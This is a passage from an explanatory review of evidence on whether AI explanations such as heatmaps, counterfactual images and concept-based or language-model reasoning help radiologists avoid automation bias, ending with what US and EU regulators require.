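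But the heatmaps may account for all of this improvement or hardly any of it. The radiologists had already seen every image once, which by itself would make the second reading faster and probably more accurate. The heatmaps may also have revealed the model's answer, and the model was right on 99.5 per cent of its test images. A radiologist who copied its answers would have done almost as well. Nady and colleagues don't describe a reading with the model's answer but without a heatmap, the condition that made the neurosurgeon study informative. They also don't mention a gap between the two readings or a change in their order.

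The number of images makes the result look more certain than it is. The model's test set also had 912 images, from 24 patients. If the radiologists read that set, each patient contributed 38 images on average, and all the errors in the first reading could have come from one difficult patient.

### When the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Supporters of explanations hope to reduce it by giving doctors something to check. In the largest test that Ud Din and colleagues found, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not make them less likely to follow incorrect suggestions. The researchers had designed the explanations by hand, so a poor saliency method can't account for the result.

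One possible reason is that doctors don't examine an explanation more closely when they most need to. An eye-tracking study that also used handmade explanations found that physicians paid no more attention to them when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. A doctor who doesn't yet suspect a mistake has no particular reason to study the explanation that could raise that suspicion.

Explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In a study that tested several explanation formats, including SHAP, ten clinicians followed the AI's advice 86 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately included misclassified cases. In another, which explained predictions with named attributes and typical examples, six clinicians became more confident in the AI's predictions, whether or not those predictions were correct. Both studies are tiny, but their results are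 consistent with the drop in rejected predictions among Senoner's radiologists.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, studied what happens when the AI is often wrong. They recruited 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to judge X-rays of arms and hands. The model had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in this study. Participants gave an opinion on each examination, saw a Grad-CAM heatmap and could then change their opinion. They saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence only after that. The table shows their average accuracy at each stage.

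| Examinations | No AI | After heatmap | After AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI was right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI was wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Pathology present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |

The heatmap did not improve accuracy overall, even when the AI was right, while the diagnosis did. On examinations with pathology, the heatmap significantly reduced participants' accuracy (p = 0.015). Students were more easily swayed than qualified radiographers, reporting that they changed their minds after 23.5 per cent of heatmaps, compared with 14.3 per cent. When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points between the first and last stages.

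Part of the problem may be that participants saw the heatmap before they knew the AI's diagnosis. A bright patch on a wrist could then mean either that the AI had found a fracture there or merely that it had checked that area. A hospital would normally show the map and the diagnosis together. The participants were also barely better than chance at the start, and more than 40 per cent of them did the study on a phone, so the results are weak evidence about practice at a proper workstation.

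Rainey and colleagues found that people noticed the AI's poor performance. On a scale from 0 to 5, average trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. Lower trust was appropriate for this model, but it didn't protect them from the model's individual mistakes, because people who know that an AI is often wrong still don't know which answers to reject.

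*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations that pointed to an area of the X-ray with explanations that gave more general reasoning and similar images from earlier examinations. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports that 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The type of explanation affected both their diagnoses and their trust in the AI, even when they were unaware of it. Surveys that ask physicians how explanations affect them can therefore miss this influence.

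An explanation may also help clinicians catch one kind of mistake but not another. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* studied how radiologists use AI to judge how far a cancer has spread. In its interviews, one type of explanation let them check the AI's findings lesion by lesion. It didn't let them check how the AI got from the lesions to the cancer's stage, which determines the treatment, and heatmaps have the same limit.

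### Use in hospitals

Ud Din and colleagues classify only four of the 51 studies as set in real or near-real patient care. In one, from 2020, researchers added an AI with Grad-CAM heatmaps to an emergency department's routine to detect COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays. The model was accurate, but the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses.

This could be a failure of the heatmaps, but the emergency doctors may have had better evidence than the X-ray, or may already have agreed with the AI. Heatmaps also could not improve diagnoses that were already correct. In a more recent study at three centres, clinicians who used a real-time explainable system were significantly better at grading narrowed carotid arteries on ultrasound. The results may differ because grading an artery depends largely on the image, while emergency doctors can also examine the patient.

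None of the 51 studies measured whether patients did better, and none followed clinicians long enough to show whether they learn when to rely on an AI, stop looking at its explanations, or lose skill at reading scans without it. A one-hour experiment can't show these effects, which are important for a tool that doctors may use every day for years.

Ud Din and colleagues also say that this field has no randomised controlled trials. Their review does not cite the experiments by Jabbour and by Senoner, which randomly assigned clinicians to see heatmaps or not. Those experiments used prepared cases and did not affect anyone's care, so the review is correct if "trial" means a study of patients. Still, the evidence on decisions is somewhat stronger than the review suggests.

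### Examples, counterfactuals and concepts

Heatmaps do little against automation bias, but other kinds of explanation might do more. Ud Din and colleagues think explanations based on examples, which appear in 11 of their studies, are the most promising. Some show the doctor similar past cases. Others use counterfactual images, in which a generative network redraws the patient's X-ray until the model's diagnosis changes. The doctor can then compare the two images to see what changed the diagnosis, such as a white patch fading from the lung.

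The study that Ud Din and colleagues call the strongest evidence randomly assigned 118 people to see counterfactual X-rays, LIME explanations or relevance maps made with LRP. Counterfactuals scored highest on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, although Ud Din and colleagues count them among their 861 clinicians. A layperson may find a counterfactual X-ray easier to follow than LIME's superpixels, but a radiologist may notice that it also differs from the original in ways unrelated to the disease. The study is good evidence that newcomers find counterfactuals easy to understand, but it provides no evidence that counterfactuals improve diagnoses.

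The only two positive results among the six direct tests of safety also came from this family. In one, 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and their accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent without signs of complacency. In the other, ten clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and matched their trust more closely to the AI's performance. The same researcher, Federico Cabitza, led both studies, so the results need to be replicated elsewhere. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that these formats work because the doctor has to compare alternatives, whereas a heatmap encourages a quick look. That is plausible, but it would mean that part of the benefit comes from slowing the doctor down.

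Concept-based explanations describe a prediction in medical terms, such as the presence of an anatomical landmark. In the largest test, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged them useful in roughly three quarters of cases when assessing fetal growth on ultrasound. In a study of prostate MRI, ten radiologists rated attribution heatmaps poorly, mainly because they highlighted the wrong areas. In another, seven radiologists liked an interactive concept-based system and scored lesions more accurately with it. The two groups used different systems, so the different results may not be due to the type of explanation.

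Clinicians do not always prefer explanations that use examples. The neurosurgeons in Khan's study ranked similar training images last, below even the outlines with no explanation, because three pictures at once were too much to take in during an operation. They also doubted that images a model rates as similar are similar in the ways that matter to a surgeon.

Language models explain their advice in words, and these explanations can also lead clinicians to follow wrong advice. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that compared ways of presenting a model's reasoning to radiologists. They were most accurate when the model explained its answer step by step, and they also relied on its advice more appropriately. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow incorrect suggestions, even though doctors use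 this format among themselves.

### What regulators ask for

According to the University of Michigan, the US Food and Drug Administration had by 2023 called on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems, which include most AI that reads scans, to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It also requires that the people who oversee these systems be able to guard against automation bias. For medical devices, these duties apply from 2027 at the earliest. Neither the American guidance nor the European law prescribes heatmaps. Ud Din and colleagues argue that no empirical evidence supports the assumption that any explanation makes an AI safer. A developer who relies on heatmaps to meet such rules would therefore need to test them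 with clinicians, including on cases that the AI gets wrong.
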